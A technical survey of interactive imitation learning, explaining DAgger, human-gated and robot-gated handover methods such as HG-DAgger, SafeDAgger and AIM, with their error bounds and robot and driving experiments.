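# Imitation learning in which the learner asks an expert to take over

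## Why imitation learners need an expert during training

Imitation learning trains a robot, a vehicle or a program to do a task by copying an expert. Nobody has to write down rules for the task or a way to score performance. In the simplest version, the expert finishes demonstrating the task before the learner first acts. In interactive versions, the expert stays available while the learner practises, and some include a gate, which is a rule that determines at each moment whether the learner or the expert is in control.

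### A car that learns to steer

A car learning to keep to its lane is always in some state, which includes its position in the lane, its speed, the bend of the road and the traffic around it. The car has no direct access to all of this. It receives an observation, such as a frame from a forward-facing camera, and must produce an action, here a steering angle. A policy is a rule that maps observations to actions. Zhang and Cho (2016) set up the problem in these terms in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They distinguish state from observation because the expert often has more information than the learner. Their expert was a program with access to everything in a driving simulator, while their learner had only the pixels. Most authors write "state" for both when the difference does not matter.

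The expert can be a human driver or a program, and papers also call it the supervisor or the reference policy. The learner is the policy in training, which some papers call the novice.

Behaviour cloning is the most direct way to train a car to drive. The expert drives, the car records each camera frame together with the expert's steering angle, and a supervised learning algorithm fits a policy that predicts the angle from the frame. The usual measure of error is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded angles, averaged over the recording. ALVINN, Dean Pomerleau's driving network of the late 1980s, worked this way and had a single hidden layer.

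### How a small error becomes a large one

Supervised learning assumes that a prediction doesn't affect which examples come next. This is true for a spam filter, which receives the same next message whether or not it misjudged the last one, but not for a policy that drives a car. If the policy steers slightly too far left in a bend, the car ends up closer to the edge of the lane than the expert ever drove, so the recording of the expert's driving has few or no examples of what to do there. The policy's next steering angle is therefore likely to be worse, which takes the car further out, to where the recording has no relevant examples. This mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the learner meets when it acts is called distribution shift.

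A policy can have low error on held-out expert data and still perform poorly when it drives. *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, a 2021 paper, describes this gap as often dramatic, traces its first observation to Pomerleau in 1989, and finds it again in recent self-driving work.

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help either. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a controller to steer a kart in a video game, on a floating track that the kart could fall off. Extra laps by the human expert did not improve behaviour cloning, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed the kart recovering from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the demonstrations never showed what to do when pressed against one. The cloned player often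 got stuck in that position.

*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) describes a small quadrotor that learned to fly through forest from a human pilot's example. The pilot avoided trees early, so most of the recording showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The learner's errors soon left it heading straight for a trunk, closer than the pilot had ever allowed, and the data contained no example of the hard turn it needed.

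### What the error can cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a number on the damage. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Write J(π) for the expected total cost of letting policy π act for all T steps, π* for the expert's policy and π̂ for the learner's. Let e be the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states *the expert* visits. Then for behaviour cloning

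J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + e T².

If a policy disagrees with the expert 1% of the time (e = 0.01) over T = 100 steps, its extra cost can reach 0.01 × 100² = 100. That is also the highest total cost possible in 100 steps, so 99% agreement with the expert guarantees nothing about the policy's total cost.

Suppose the chance of a first mistake is 1% at every step and the car, once off the road, stays off. Over 100 steps, it has a 63% chance of leaving the road and spends an average of about 37 steps off it. To spend all 100 steps off the road, the car must make its mistake at step 1. A policy that is always wrong at step 1 of the expert's route and always right at steps 2 to 100 still has an average error of 1%, but the car never reaches the later steps of the route. The bound is tight because cloning does this badly on some problems, though not necessarily on a given road.

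Error can grow faster than T². That rate applies to the setting above, where each action either matches the expert's or does not and the penalty per step is bounded. Steering angles, by contrast, are continuous, and an error in one can feed back through the physics of the vehicle. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) includes a theorem in which a policy with a small supervised error still accumulates error that doubles with each step. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof that in continuous control no change to the learning procedure alone can rule out exponential growth, so something else, such as the data, has to change.

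### DAgger

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, changes the training data by letting the learner make mistakes during training and having the expert say what it should have done. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed it in the 2011 paper, and it is still a standard remedy in robotics. For the car, the loop runs as follows.

1. The expert drives, and a first policy trains on the recording by behaviour cloning.
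2. The car drives again. At each step a weighted coin toss settles whose action the car carries out: the expert's with probability β, the learner's with probability 1 − β.
3. The expert supplies the correct action for every state the car visited, whoever was in control at the time.
4. The new pairs of states and actions join all the earlier ones, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, usually with a smaller β each time. At the end the designer keeps the policy that did best in validation.

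The coin is used because early policies are poor. Without the expert, they reach states that a better policy would never visit, and labels for those states are mostly wasted. A common schedule sets β to 1 in the first round and multiplies it by a fixed factor p after each round. The theory requires only that the average of β over all rounds shrinks to zero. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tried nine values of p on Super Mario Bros. and got their best results with 0.5, while 0.9 kept the expert in control for too long and slowed learning. On the kart track they used the simplest schedule, in which the expert drove in the first round and the learner drove alone from then on. The kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds of one lap each, and it never fell off after fifteen.

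Online learning, the study of predictions made one after another, gives a reason why this loop should work in general. Each round measures how far the current policy departs from the expert on the states that policy itself reaches. Retraining on everything collected so far is a known online learning strategy, and under suitable conditions it has "no regret", which means that its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. If that average is low, at least one of the policies must have done well on the states it reaches when it drives.

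The resulting bound is

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + u e′ T + a constant.

Here e′ is the error of that best policy in hindsight on the states collected over all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The result assumes a strongly convex loss, unlimited driving in each round, and a number of rounds roughly proportional to u times T.

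DAgger's advantage over behaviour cloning depends on mistakes being recoverable. If the car has drifted towards the edge of its lane, an expert can bring it back within a few steps, so u is small and does not depend on the length of the journey. With e′ = 0.01, T = 100 and u = 1, the main term is 1, compared with 100 for behaviour cloning. With u = 5, it is 5. But if the wrong action sends the car over a cliff, no expert can help, so u can be as large as T and the term rises to 100.

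Setting both e and e′ to 0.01 also makes the comparison slightly too favorable to DAgger. Cloning's e is measured on states along the expert's route, while e′ is measured on states the learners reached, which can be harder to learn. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this problem in simulation in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*. A point-like robot had to reach a goal in a plane where one region had different dynamics from the rest. A single linear policy could match the expert along the direct route. DAgger kept straying into the other region, tried to fit both regions with one linear policy, and never matched the expert's performance, whereas learning from plain demonstrations did. Theorists have since sharpened the estimates of how many labels each method needs, but those estimates still depend on recoverability.

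### Two practical faults

DAgger needs a label for every state the car visits. Zhang and Cho measure a method's demand on the expert by its number of queries, which for DAgger is the number of training examples collected after the first stage. The kart experiment used 20 rounds of about 1,000 images at five images a second. That is some 20,000 labels, or more than an hour of continuous attention to steer one kart around one track. The Super Mario experiment used 100,000 labels, which was practical because the expert was a planning program.

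People also label badly when their actions are not carried out. The computer recorded the drone pilot's joystick commands but did not execute them. Without seeing the aircraft respond, the pilot tended to turn too hard, and the corrections came late because the pilot was not controlling the drone's moves. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues added a line to the camera picture to show roughly where each command would have led, and let the pilot label recordings replayed at a third of the speed. Both changes helped, though with slow replay the pilot needs three minutes to label each minute of flight.

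Laskey and colleagues compared demonstrations with after-the-fact labels by having ten students teach a robot arm to push one object clear of its neighbours. Each student first steered the arm through 20 demonstrations, then did two further sets of 40, in varying order. They steered the arm again for one set, and for the other they watched half-speed video of the learner and marked what it should have done. Each policy trained on the first 20 demonstrations plus one of the two sets. Policies trained entirely on steering succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained with after-the-fact labels about 40%. Five of the students then tried to reproduce their own steering commands in the labelling interface. The correlation between their labels and the original commands was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for forward and backward motion.

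The study was small, with ten people and one task, and bad labels may not explain the whole gap, since the learner's runs also contained awkward recoveries that are hard to imitate whoever the expert is. Still, the same paper's simulations, which used a flawless program as the expert, suggest that the human experts contributed to the gap. In those simulations, DAgger clearly beat demonstrations when the policy was linear and matched them when the policy was flexible enough to represent the expert's.

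### What a gate changes

The drone flights had one more rule. If a crash looked likely, the pilot could take over for real. That is a gate, if a crude one, and it can be made the centre of the method. Let g(s) be 1 when the expert should control the car in state s and 0 when the learner should. The action carried out is then

a = g(s) π*(s) + (1 − g(s)) π̂(s).

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that the original DAgger also fits this formula, with a coin flip weighted by β as its gate. The coin flip ignores the state, so even a highly unsafe action by the learner is executed with probability 1 − β, as Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) observe in *EnsembleDAgger*. A useful gate instead tests whether the learner needs help in the current state.

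This reduces the number of labels needed, because the expert supplies actions only in the states the test selects. It also improves the labels, because the car follows the expert's commands while the expert is in control, so the expert can feel the response and adjust. This requires an unbroken stretch of control. Kelly and colleagues argue that tossing a coin at every step to decide who drives can spoil the feedback, since an expert whose commands take effect only some of the time may feel something like a lag in the steering and start to overcorrect. A larger β gives the expert more control and should improve the labels, but it also moves the method back towards behaviour cloning.

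A gated car never reaches the states beyond the point where the expert steps in, so its data are only part of what DAgger's theory calls for. For the drone, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues note that the guarantees still hold as long as some learnable policy can stay inside the region the pilot considered safe.

Gated systems differ a good deal in detail, but nearly all have the same five parts:

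- The request signal is a number, computed at each step, that should rise when the learner needs help. It may estimate the distance between the learner's action and the expert's, the unfamiliarity of the state, or the chance of failure. In human-gated systems the expert's own judgement takes its place.
- The threshold is the level of the signal at which the system calls the expert. Set low, it wastes the expert's time; set high, it lets mistakes through.
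- The takeover is the passage of control to the expert, who may need a moment to grasp the situation.
- The return rule determines when the learner gets control back. Zhang and Cho apply the same test in both directions, at every step. Other designs use a separate, stricter condition for the return, so that control does not flicker back and forth around a single threshold.
- Retraining adds the expert's new actions to the data and fits the policy again. If the signal itself comes from a trained model, that model needs an update too, because the new policy will fail in different places.

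One unbroken stretch of expert control, from takeover to return, is an intervention.

Signals that estimate the chance of failure usually rely on value functions from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A value function V(s) is the expected total reward from state s onwards under a given policy. If the only reward is 1 for finishing the task, and later rewards count as much as early ones, V(s) is the probability of success from s. A related function, Q(s, a), is the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Temporal-difference learning estimates these functions without waiting for the end of each run. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it applies the update V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γ V(s′) − V(s)], where α is a small step size and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards.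 If the car's estimated chance of finishing is 0.9 in one state and 0.6 in the next, then with r = 0, γ = 1 and α = 0.1, the first estimate drops to 0.87. Over many runs, these updates lower the estimates for states that led up to a crash, so a gate can call the expert while there is still room to steer.

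## Handovers decided by the human and handovers decided by the robot

In a human-gated system, the expert watches the learner and decides when to take control and when to give it back. In a robot-gated system, a program decides when to request the expert and when the learner should resume. Some systems allow both kinds of handover, including one that appeared two years before DAgger.

### Confidence-Based Autonomy

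In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, Chernova and Veloso (2009) taught a simulated car to drive on a busy highway. The car moved at a fixed 60 mph among others doing 20 to 40 mph, so it could avoid collisions only by staying in its lane or moving left or right. Their method combines requests from the car with corrections from the teacher. The car requests a demonstration if its state is far from the training data or its classifier has low confidence in the action it picked. Otherwise, the car acts alone while the teacher watches. When the teacher sees a mistake, they supply the action the car should have taken, and the program attaches that correction to the earlier state in which the car made the bad decision.

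Chernova and Veloso also tested requests and corrections separately. Every version started from the same 300 demonstrations, each consisting of one state paired with one correct action.

| Who chose the demonstrations | Demonstrations in total | Share of test time in contact with another car |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher, guessing in advance what the car needed | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| The car, by requests | 504 | 1.9% |
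| The teacher, by corrections | 547 | 0% |
| Both, by requests and corrections | 703 | 0% |

With requests alone, the car needed fewer than half as many demonstrations as the teacher chose in advance. But it stopped asking while it was still merging too close to other cars and touching their bumpers. It made this mistake with high confidence, so it never requested help with it. Corrections removed the fault, but only after the car had made the mistake. The car had 278 collisions during training with corrections alone, against 188 with both requests and corrections. The combined version used about 150 more demonstrations than corrections alone, largely because the car asked about states in which it would have acted correctly anyway. Requests supplied 83% of the combined version's demonstrations, most of them early, while corrections supplied 73% of the last hundred.

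The only teacher was one of the two authors, Chernova and Veloso, and teaching was easier in the simulator than it would be on a real road. The simulator paused whenever the car asked for help, and for the corrections-only test they slowed it from five frames a second to two so that the teacher could respond accurately.

### HG-DAgger

HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger, drops the requests. The learner drives until the human judges that the car has entered an unsafe state. The human then takes over, steers back to safety without interruption, and returns control. Kelly and colleagues call the states that the human considers safe the permitted set, P. The gate formula is the same as before, with g(s) equal to 0 if s is in P and 1 if it is not, except that the learner acts on its observation o:

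a = g(s) π*(s) + (1 − g(s)) π̂(o).

The human reveals P by taking over, so nobody has to write it down. After each round, the method adds the pairs (o, π*(s)) from steps with g(s) = 1 to the data and discards the steps that the learner drove.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary vehicles. They trained a first policy by behaviour cloning on 10,000 labels, then gave each method five more rounds of about 2,000 labels. HG-DAgger's last round was smaller because by then the human seldom had to take over. In simulation, HG-DAgger improved faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became erratic in later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the human's labels got worse as the learner drove more of the time under DAgger's coin toss.

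They then repeated the training on a real car, with obstacles that existed only in software. The expert saw the obstacles on a display and drove with a second steering wheel and pedals while a safety driver sat in the car. Turning the wheel took control from the learner, and pressing a button gave it back. In the final test, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and one road departure, and the behaviour-cloning policy had one collision and six departures. The HG-DAgger policy's steering angles were also 21% closer to the human's than the DAgger policy's were, on a standard measure of distance between distributions.

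These counts come from very little driving. The published rates per metre imply that the DAgger and behaviour-cloning policies each covered about a kilometre, so HG-DAgger and DAgger differ by only one event on each measure. Kelly and colleagues warn that the small sample limits statistical significance and present the result mainly as a reason for further tests. The six departures under behaviour cloning are harder to explain by chance, but they only confirm that corrective data helps, which earlier work on DAgger had already established.

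### Learning from interventions and from their absence

HG-DAgger learns only from what the human does while in control. The timing of the human's interventions is also informative, as are the long stretches when the human leaves the learner alone.

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, argue against discarding the learner's own steps, because a policy retrained without them can change its behaviour a great deal and then fail in new places where nobody has yet intervened. Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression, keeps both the human's and the learner's steps but draws half of each training batch from each. If the human controlled 10% of the steps, each human step counts nine times as much as a learner step. The extra weight suits manipulation because people tend to intervene at bottlenecks, such as fitting a pod into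 a coffee machine, where only a precise sequence of movements works.

In tests of Intervention Weighted Regression and HG-DAgger, remote operators controlled a simulated robot arm by moving a smartphone. Each operator gave 30 demonstrations, then corrected the policy over three rounds. On a task of threading a rod through a ring, Intervention Weighted Regression succeeded 87.3% of the time and HG-DAgger 75.3%. Training on an equal amount of ordinary demonstration gave 76.7%, so HG-DAgger's corrections helped no more than plain demonstrations on this task. On a coffee-making task with three operators, the success rates were 87.5% for Intervention Weighted Regression, 69.6% for HG-DAgger and 64.9% for demonstrations.

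Most of the gap came from how the methods used their data, rather than from differences in the data each had collected. When Mandlekar and colleagues applied their training rule to the final data that HG-DAgger had collected, success rose to 87.3% on threading and 85.6% on coffee. The rebalancing also mattered, since keeping the learner's steps without it gave 74.7% success on threading.

Intervention Weighted Regression copies the learner's uncorrected actions as if they were good. Expert Intervention Learning instead treats them as good enough. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, give each state and action a cost Q(s, a), and the learner always picks the action with the lowest cost. Training adjusts the costs to satisfy three conditions, where B is a fixed threshold:

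- Q(s, a) ≤ B for steps that the learner drove without being stopped.
- Q(s, a) > B for the learner's last steps before a takeover.
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for steps that the human drove, where a is the human's action and a′ is any alternative.

Each violated condition adds a penalty proportional to the size of the violation. HG-DAgger in effect uses only the condition on the human's steps. Spencer and colleagues prove that a policy can therefore imitate the recoveries almost perfectly and still do arbitrarily badly at avoiding the situations that require them.

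They saw a mild form of this on a real one-tenth-scale car that was learning to take a right-hand corner. HG-DAgger needed 223 steps of human control before the car drove without collisions, and Expert Intervention Learning needed 311, the reverse of their order in simulation. But the HG-DAgger policy weaved, scoring 0.0217 on a measure of steering jerkiness, against 0.0135 for Expert Intervention Learning and 0.0114 for the human. Its data consisted largely of the sharp swerves away from walls that people make when they rescue a car.

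The same study varied how readily a simulated expert stepped in. An expert who intervened too soon had to provide more labels for the same result, because the learner seldom got far enough to make a mistake it could learn from. The learner also gained little when the expert intervened too late.

Both methods need a rule for what an absence of intervention means. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, replace that rule with a model of the human's decision. A person usually has to decide whether to step in before seeing the robot's next action, so the decision depends on what they expect the robot to do. It also depends on how much worse that would be than their own choice, and on how much effort it takes to intervene. In the model, the probability that a human who would take action a_h steps in is

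Φ(Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c).

Q is now a value, so higher is better. The expectation is over the actions a′ that the human thinks the robot may take, c is the effort of intervening, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With c = 1, the human steps in 16% of the time when they expect the robot to do as well as they would, and 84% of the time when the gap in value is 2. If intervening is more awkward and c = 3, the human steps in only 16% of the time at that same gap, so inaction is much weaker evidence that the robot is doing well.

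Korkmaz and Bıyık train the policy together with a second network that represents the human's expectations, so that the predicted interventions match the real ones. In a task where a real robot arm had to push an octagonal block through a matching hole, the policy reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each, while the other imitation methods they tested improved little. In a separate study with ten participants, the model predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural network classifier. However, the model uses only the current state, though people often wait to see whether a robot will recover, and it assumes people can accurately predict what the robot will do.

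All three methods depend on the human paying attention. If the operator looks away for ten seconds, the data shows no intervention during that time, and the methods treat this as approval.

### Corrections for large robot models

Since 2025, human gating has become a common way to improve vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers first train these models on many hours of demonstrations from various robots and tasks, then adapt them to particular jobs. A human operator watches the robot attempt the job and takes over when it fails. Kelly and colleagues used the same gate with a much smaller driving policy.

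Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DeMaVLA*, follow HG-DAgger closely. Their 6.6-billion-parameter model controls two arms that fold shirts, trousers, towels and skirts. It trained first on about 5,000 hours of demonstrations. An operator then watched it fold and took over when it was failing, and only the operator's steps were added to the data. The operator steps in less often as the model improves, and Su and colleagues suggest using the intervention rate to decide whether to collect more data. However, the rate would also fall if the operator became more tolerant or less attentive. HG-DAgger is now standard enough that RLinf, an open-source training library, includes it ready-made. The library's guide, *Using HG-DAgger with Franka*, shows how to run it on a real robot arm, with a setting that saves only the expert's steps.

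*SOP* (2026), from the robot maker AgiBot, shortens the delay between a correction and its effect. Ten two-armed robots worked at the same time on restocking groceries, folding laundry and assembling boxes. They sent their experience, including human corrections, to a central computer that kept retraining one shared model and sending it back. With HG-DAgger as the training method, three hours of this produced success rates of 94% on groceries (200 trials), 96% on laundry (50 trials) and 98% on boxes (50 trials).

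The same paper compares corrections with further demonstrations. For a model trained on half the usual pre-training data, 80 more hours of demonstrations raised success from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of practice with corrections raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. The three hours are clock time, and these smaller experiments used up to four robots, so the total may have been up to twelve robot-hours, which is still far less than 80.

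Other developers combine corrections with reinforcement learning. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Physical Intelligence that learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and human-gated corrections. A learned value function estimates how close the robot is to finishing. The policy then trains on all the data, with an extra input that marks whether each action improved on the value function's estimate. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of jobs completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. Because the method combines several sources of data, these figures cannot show how much the corrections contributed.

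Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training in Deployment*, train on the policy's own movements without using a value function. They label each stretch of movement as produced by the human or the policy, and the model receives this label as an input during training. When the robot later works alone, they set the label to "human". This lets the model learn from the policy's movements without being prompted to reproduce them. The robot practised four two-armed tasks, including folding a towel and packing a chain into a box, and each training session took less than an hour.

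On one of those tasks, fitting a screwdriver bit into a holder, the model completed 80.0% of the steps. It completed 67.5% when trained only on the human's part of the new data, and 65.0% when trained on everything without labels. The task has two steps and each version had 20 attempts, so these are 32, 27 and 26 steps out of 40. The gap is consistent with Mandlekar and colleagues' results but too small to be conclusive. Gu and colleagues also found that updating the model during the session gave about the same final performance as collecting corrections first and training afterwards. The advantage of updating during the session is that the robot improves while the operator is still there.

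### The case for each design

The screwdriver task also shows how much attention human gating takes. The human controlled 1,432 of 38,839 frames, or 3.7%. At 30 frames a second, that is 48 seconds of control in nearly 22 minutes of watching. Human gating therefore required far fewer labels than full demonstration but saved the operator almost no time. Robot gating can free the operator to do something else, but if the learner sometimes fails without requesting help, someone still has to watch.

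Human gating also needs a person who can react in time. Kelly and colleagues call HG-DAgger unsuitable wherever the expert cannot quickly spot and respond to danger. Someone supervising a robot that folds towels can easily do this, but someone supervising a car at highway speed may not be able to. A request from the robot could give earlier warning, but the person may not have been following events. Chernova and Veloso avoid this problem by assuming that the learner can stop and wait, which is usually true of a robot arm but not of a moving car. Spencer and colleagues object that robot gating can break up the human's control much as DAgger's coin toss does, and that rapid switching can make the vehicle unstable. Their objection applies to systems that switch at every step, and is weaker if the human keeps control for a while after each request.

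People and programs also miss different errors. A person who knows the task can recognise a bad merge even when the policy's estimated uncertainty is low. But people are poor at guessing what a learner has yet to learn, as the 1,300 demonstrations chosen in advance suggest, and they may not foresee a failure until the robot starts to move. A program can measure how unfamiliar a state is, or how uncertain the policy is, before anything visibly goes wrong.

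Human gating requires someone to watch each robot, so with several robots there are soon too few people. Chernova and Veloso extended their method to teach several robots at once, which worked because a robot that is unsure waits for the teacher.

Human gating therefore suits a single robot that makes slow, visible mistakes and has an operator present anyway. It is also simpler because it needs no request signal, which may be why developers of large robot models have adopted it so widely. Robot gating makes more sense when one person must help many robots, or when problems are hard to see from outside.

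A hybrid of robot requests and human corrections justifies its extra demonstrations when mistakes during training are serious. In Chernova and Veloso's test, adding requests to corrections cut training collisions by about a third. Kelly and colleagues object that requests bring back the switching that HG-DAgger was meant to avoid, although a hybrid could let the human keep control for as long as they want after each request. A designer can also change the balance during training by starting with a cautious threshold for requests while the learner is poor and relaxing it as the learner improves. If the threshold is set so that the learner never asks, only corrections remain.

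## Requests triggered by predicted disagreement with the expert

A robot-gated system can request help when the discrepancy, the distance between the learner's action and the expert's action in the same state, is large. Measuring the discrepancy requires the expert's action, so measuring it at every step would not reduce the expert's workload. One solution is to predict the discrepancy from the expert's earlier actions.

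### SafeDAgger

Zhang and Cho proposed this in SafeDAgger, which adds a second, smaller network called the safety policy. The safety policy takes the features that the learner's network has extracted from the camera frame and estimates the probability, p, that the learner's steering is close enough to the expert's.

The safety policy trains on frames for which the expert's steering angle is already on record. The program compares that angle with the one the learner would choose, ignoring the brake, and gives each frame a label c:

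c = 1 (safe) if ‖π̂(o) − π*(s)‖² ≤ τ, and c = 0 (unsafe) otherwise.

The threshold τ is fixed in advance. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all the frames:

−[c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)].

An unsafe frame adds 0.11 to the sum if the network assigned it a 10% chance of being safe, and 2.3 if the network assigned it a 90% chance. Some of the frames come from a separate recording that the learner never trained on. A learner usually makes smaller errors on its own training data than elsewhere, so a safety policy trained only on that data would overestimate how often the learner is safe.

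The full loop runs as follows.

1. The expert drives and records two sets of frames. The learner trains on one set, and the safety policy trains on both.
2. The car drives. At each step, the learner has control if the safety policy predicts "safe", and the expert has control otherwise.
3. The program keeps only the frames that the safety policy marked unsafe, together with the expert's actions.
4. The learner retrains on all the frames kept so far. The safety policy retrains as well.
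5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat.

Step 3 reduces the number of expert labels needed. But if the safety policy wrongly marks a frame safe, nobody records what the expert would have done there, so neither network can learn from the mistake.

Zhang and Cho argue that the safety policy's task is easier than the learner's, because it may only have to distinguish a crowded road from an empty one. In the sample frames they inspected, it seemed to react to other cars and to the start of sharp bends. They also suggest that raising τ gradually would preserve much of DAgger's theoretical guarantee, since the learner always drives when τ is high enough. But step 3 would then keep no frames, so the method would need a different rule for collecting data.

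### The racing-simulator test

Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator, using seven tracks for training and three for testing. The expert was a rule-based program rather than a human. It followed its lane, changed lanes to pass slower cars, or braked. In the runs with traffic, the same program drove 40 other cars around each training track.

The threshold for the squared difference between the learner's and the expert's steering was 0.0025. Steering ran from −1 to 1, so the two could differ by 0.05, or 2.5% of the full range. After behaviour cloning, 77.7% of the training examples were within the threshold, and the other 22.3% were marked unsafe.

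Each test lasted up to three laps per track and stopped if the car left the road. The behaviour-cloning policy could not drive reliably by itself, but it completed its laps with the gate on. The expert drove 7.11% of the time without traffic and 10.81% with it.

The learner then trained for three more rounds. SafeDAgger and DAgger each added 30,000 frames in each of the first two rounds and 10,000 in the third. SafeDAgger added frames that its safety policy had marked unsafe, while DAgger drew its frames at random from as many as 390,000 per round. After the third round, the SafeDAgger learner drove the test tracks without fault when the gate was off, and it had improved much faster than the DAgger learner. Since both methods added the same number of frames, the advantage came from which frames they added. The expert's share of the driving also fell from round to round, but much more slowly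 with DAgger than with SafeDAgger.

These percentages are a poor guide to how much work a human would have, because they do not include the number of separate handovers. The program could also take over for a single frame, a thirtieth of a second, without any loss, which a human could not do. In one extra run, Zhang and Cho trained the safety policy to predict disagreement one second ahead and saw a similar trend. A second's notice is more realistic for a person, but the expert in that run was still the program.

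### Why disagreement is an imperfect sign of danger

A learner that predicts its disagreement with the expert perfectly can still misjudge danger. In an example from Menda and colleagues, a vehicle in open space can depart far from the expert's action without harm, but near a wall a slight departure can cause a crash. A single threshold on predicted disagreement is therefore too strict in open space or too loose near the wall.

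The rule was tested on a simulated pendulum that the learner had to balance upright. The gate used the true discrepancy between the learner's output and the expert's, not a network's prediction of it, so any fault lay in the rule. It let the learner act in scattered patches of the state space, some of them far from any training data, where the two outputs matched by chance. These patches were often dangerous, and a chance match in one state is no reason to expect a match in the next. The rule also seldom let the learner move the pendulum away from the expert's usual path, so the new data was probably little more informative than ordinary demonstrations.

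Robot arms have the same problem. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, measured how much harm a small error can do at each moment of a task. They trained an adversary, a second policy that adds small disturbances to the robot's actions to make it fail, along with a value function F that is higher when failure is more likely. The criticality of a state is

C(s) = max F(s, a + δ) − F(s, a),

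where a is the expert's action and the maximum is over all disturbances δ within a fixed limit. When a simulated arm picked up a hammer, criticality peaked as the gripper lined up with the handle, before it had touched anything. An error of the same size while the arm was still reaching for the hammer could be corrected later.

To test whether these scores were meaningful, Ciftci and colleagues gave critical states more weight in behaviour cloning. Average success over four simulated tasks rose from 48.5% to 61.5%, although peg insertion did not improve. Weighting states by how close the gripper was to the object instead cut average success to 2%, so closeness was a poor substitute for criticality. A gate could in principle use criticality to tighten its threshold in critical states, but the experiments used it only to weight and select training data.

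Disagreement can also occur when the learner is right. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm in 24 training runs across three tasks. They scored each action with a value function from a separately trained reference policy. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. Sometimes the human and the robot had chosen different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A gate that measures distance from the expert's action would call for help even when the learner's grasp from the other side was good.

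### The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, still base requests on disagreement but try to predict it. Their method, AIM, learns a function Q(s, a) that should be close to +1 for an action the expert would override and close to −1 for one the expert would accept. High values therefore indicate bad actions, the reverse of an ordinary value function.

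Let a_h be the expert's recorded action in state s, and let a_r be the action the current learner would take there. Let f(a_r, a_h) be 1 if ‖a_r − a_h‖² is greater than a tolerance ε, and 0 otherwise. The first loss is an average over the states in which the expert has acted:

L₁ = (Q(s, a_h) + 1)² + f(a_r, a_h) (Q(s, a_r) − 1)².

The first term pulls the score of the expert's action towards −1, and the second, which applies only when the two actions differ by more than the tolerance, pulls that of the learner's action towards +1.

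The second loss applies temporal-difference learning to every recorded step from s to s′, whoever was in control:

L₂ = (Q(s, a) − γ max Q̄(s′, a′))².

The maximum is over the next action a′, and Q̄ is a copy of Q that updates with a delay, which keeps the target stable. There is no reward term because L₁ supplies the values +1 and −1. Training minimises L₁ + L₂.

L₂ is needed because L₁ covers only states in which the expert has acted. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, if one state has a value of 1, L₂ pulls the value of the state before it towards 0.99 and the value ten steps earlier towards about 0.90. A car heading for a row of traffic cones can therefore get a high value and request help before its steering differs from the expert's.

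In the first two runs of the driving experiments, the expert monitored the learner and intervened as in a human-gated system, which provided the data for an initial Q. After that, the learner requested help whenever Q(s, a_r) exceeded a threshold, set as a quantile of the scores on the learner's own steps. Deciding when to return control requires no prediction, because the expert is already supplying actions. The learner resumes once ‖a_r − a_h‖² is no greater than ε, which AIM sets to the average squared difference between the learner's and expert's actions on the expert's data.

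Requests become rarer as the learner's steering gets closer to the expert's. Suppose that in one bend the expert steers at 0.1 and the learner at 0.3, with ε = 0.01. The squared difference is 0.04, so f is 1 and training moves the score for 0.3 towards +1. After more practice the learner steers at 0.12. The squared difference is now 0.0004, so f is 0 and L₁ no longer raises the learner's score. L₁ still lowers the score for 0.1 towards −1, and since a neural network usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs, the score for 0.12 falls too.

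Cai and colleagues illustrate this on a simple simulated road with traffic cones and one roadblock. After 2,000 training steps the car requested help only near these obstacles, after 3,000 it no longer requested help at the roadblock, and after 4,000 it made no requests. The losses do not guarantee that requests will stop, because a quantile threshold falls along with the scores, so some states can still score above it even when the learner is doing well.

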